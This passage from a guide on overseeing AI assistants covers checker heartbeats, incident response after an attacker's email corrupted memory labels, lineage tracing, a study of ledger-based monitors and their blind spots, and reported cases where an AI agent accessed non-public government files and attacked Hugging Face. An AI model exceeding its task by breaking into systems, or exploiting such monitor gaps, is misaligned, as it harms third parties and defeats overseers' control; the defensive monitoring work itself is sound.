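| Have the checker send a signal every minute with its latest sequence number | The signal arrives and the number keeps rising | The checker has stopped or fallen behind |

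All three are necessary. The forbidden request can't replace the deliberate fault, because the checker has no violation to report as long as the gate refuses the request. The regular signal reveals a breakdown within minutes, while a daily test might not reveal it until the next day. The service that waits for the signal should run on separate machines and send its pages through a different provider, so that one outage doesn't silence both.

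Most test alarms don't need to page anyone. The alerting service can recognise the test tenant from the operator's settings, confirm that the alarm arrived and close it. The checker should process the test like any other record, since special treatment would make the result meaningless. Once a month, the test should page the engineer on call, in case they have changed phones or muted the app.

Wu requires every new check to be tested with a deliberate fault before relying on it. This practice exposed the 67 empty checks, as well as some that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. Wu also tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten of which replayed earlier incidents. The checks eventually caught all 16, but not on the first run.

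### The first hour after a page

Suppose the operator releases version 3 of the labelling code at 09:02 on the day of session s1, and the checker runs every 15 minutes. At 09:15 the checker sends one page covering 38 summaries, including seg-44, whose labels are too high. The page gives the rule, the code version, the number of violations and the identifiers, but no text from the emails.

The harness can stop all memory writes as soon as it sends the page. Google's guidance advises automating a response where this is safe, and an hour without new memories does users little harm. The harness can't stop only the dangerous writes, because it would have to identify them by labels that are now unreliable. Rule 7, which decides when an email needs approval, depends on the same labels, so the harness should ask for approval before every email until the repair is made.

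The engineer then checks which summaries have already been used. Suppose 34 of the 38 have not been used, and the other four each produced a memory entry. The most urgent is m-9, because it contains payment details.

To quarantine m-9, the harness keeps the entry but stops retrieving it. Deleting it would destroy evidence, and the supplier might really have moved. Any open session that has loaded m-9 also has to end, because the text remains in its input. The log records the quarantine as a new event, with the name of the engineer who requested it.

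To **trace forward from seg-41**, a program starts with that email, adds every segment, memory entry and tool call that lists it as a source, and repeats the search for each new item until it finds no more. At 09:30 it would return seg-44 and m-9. After session s2, it would also return seg-97 (the copy of m-9 in the model's input) and the email sent by tool call c-5. A second search lists anything the assistant wrote while one of these items was in its input. The engineer can quarantine everything from the first search immediately but should review the results of the second, since many may be unrelated to the attack. If the log doesn't record lineage, the operator has to rank entries by their apparent influence instead, as Tan and colleagues do.

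**The operator needs to find when the control began to fail.** The page only marks when the operator learned of the failure. Replaying the label rule over older records shows the earliest violation, perhaps at 09:04. The control may have been broken before then with no email to reveal it, so the failure began with the release at 09:02. If the earliest violation had come before the release, version 3 would not be the only cause.

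PCI DSS requirement 10.7.3 gives a checklist for the rest of the response. WithPCI's *Failures of any critical security control systems are responded to promptly* reproduces the seven steps, which here might lead to the following actions:

| Step in PCI DSS | Action in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Restore the security function | Return to version 2 of the labelling code |
| Document how long the failure lasted | From 09:02 until version 2 is running again and passes a test |
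| Document the cause and the repair | Version 3 labelled summaries of outside email as the user's text |
| Address security issues that arose meanwhile | Correct the 38 labels; check all four memory entries |
| Decide whether to do more | Tell u17; phone the supplier; check whether any customer or authority must be told |
| Prevent a recurrence | Have the harness compare labels before it stores a summary |
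| Resume monitoring | Store a summary with a false label and confirm that a page arrives |

PCI DSS lists restoring the control first, but the operator should not resume memory writes until someone has corrected the 38 labels. Otherwise, the gate could admit another entry from one of those summaries even while working as intended. The assessor also examines the failure records, which must include the cause, duration and repair.

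### Violations that need judgement

A person or a model has to read the conversation to find out whether the assistant told a supplier more than necessary or misled u17 about a deadline. Models make too many errors on these questions to be used for paging, so the operator should review a selection of sessions on a fixed schedule.

Wu's study suggests that such reading is worth the time. A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for it. In a review of the first 15 incidents, none of the existing checks would have fully caught the problem beforehand, and two would have given partial warning. In 12 cases, the checks had never covered that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

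The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the cases. Problems that a check had caught in time never became silent incidents, so Wu couldn't count them. The evidence also comes from one system and one unusually attentive operator. An AI model helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and no outsider checked the classifications. People can also miss failures that look like normal output. In one incident, the model received error messages in place of news and wrote a confident report about a made-up crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

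A reviewer can read only a small share of a million turns a day. Models can help choose which sessions to read, but each new question would normally require a model to read every stored session again. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid this rereading. One model reads each run once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, without knowing which policies anyone will check. Later, a model checks the ledger alone against each new policy and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

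The researchers used 900 recorded runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. The best ledgers were plain narratives with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. The same small model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, wrote the ledgers and read them. The table compares its accuracy when it read the ledger and when it read the full run. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a run that broke the policy gets a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

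| Policies | Ledger | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action, customer-service runs | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| Several facts combined, office and other tasks | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| One of these: no email to a recipient the user didn't mention | 0.840 | 0.591 |
| Sabotage while using a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

On the policies that combined several facts, the ledger reader also did better than a 31-billion-parameter model that scored 0.713 after reading the full runs. The ledger reader was significantly more accurate on four of the eight main sets of policies, and there was no significant difference on the other four. After the misdirected invoice, an operator might write the policy on unmentioned recipients, since u17 never mentioned the attacker's address.

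The ledger saves money only if it is used more than once. In SHADE-Arena, the benchmark with the longest runs of the three, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and checking it took 2,100. Reading the full run took about 30,100 tokens for each policy. The ledger is cheaper when the number of policies k satisfies

k > 32,000 ÷ (30,100 − 2,100) ≈ 1.1,

which means from the second policy onwards. Eight separate checks took about a fifth as many tokens with the ledger. An operator who already knows all the policies may save nothing. When the researchers put ten policies into one request in another test, reading the full run cost about the same and was similarly accurate.

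Even with a ledger, the scores are better for choosing sessions to review than for raising alarms. With the threshold set to flag at most 10 percent of harmless runs, the ledger reader caught 60 percent of violations of the policies that combined several facts. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 sessions contained a violation, the reader would flag 60 of them along with 990 harmless sessions. A reviewer who read all 1,050 flagged sessions would find 60 violations, compared with about ten in 1,050 chosen at random. The reviewer should still read some random sessions to learn which violations the scores miss.

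Ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long command outputs or in the wording of messages. On two policies about disclosing private information and taking actions the user hadn't requested, the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full run. Operators most need judgement on these kinds of question, so the model should read the original conversation for them. For policies about single actions, a script that listed the tool calls with their arguments did even better than the ledger, and the audit log already contains those calls and arguments.

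The writing model may also omit facts because it follows instructions in an attacker's text, a risk that Nagarajan and colleagues did not test. Every later check will miss any fact left out of the ledger, so the researchers advise operators to keep the original runs and have a person read them before any serious decision. The ledgers also contain personal data and need the same access controls as the conversations.

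### How long a failure goes unnoticed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research government spending on medicines from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed:

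| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

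None of the published accounts mentions an alarm at the time of the incident. OpenAI found it only because it began reviewing earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs, and the stored records showed which kinds of files the model had retrieved and that it had run commands on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach either, and that an investigation would examine why.

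A structural rule might have shortened the 54 days. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the model created a small test file on the server. If the harness had recorded this as a write to an outside system, a program could have checked whether anybody had authorised it. But the model sent its instructions through a public reporting page, so the harness may have logged them only as web requests. It is also unclear from the accounts whether a control should have stopped the model, so the case may be a policy violation without a control failure.

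OpenAI notified the agency 29 days after documenting the incident. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which the security team checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change its passwords and keys. An early notice is still better than a late one, but it should specify which records the sender has and has not yet checked.
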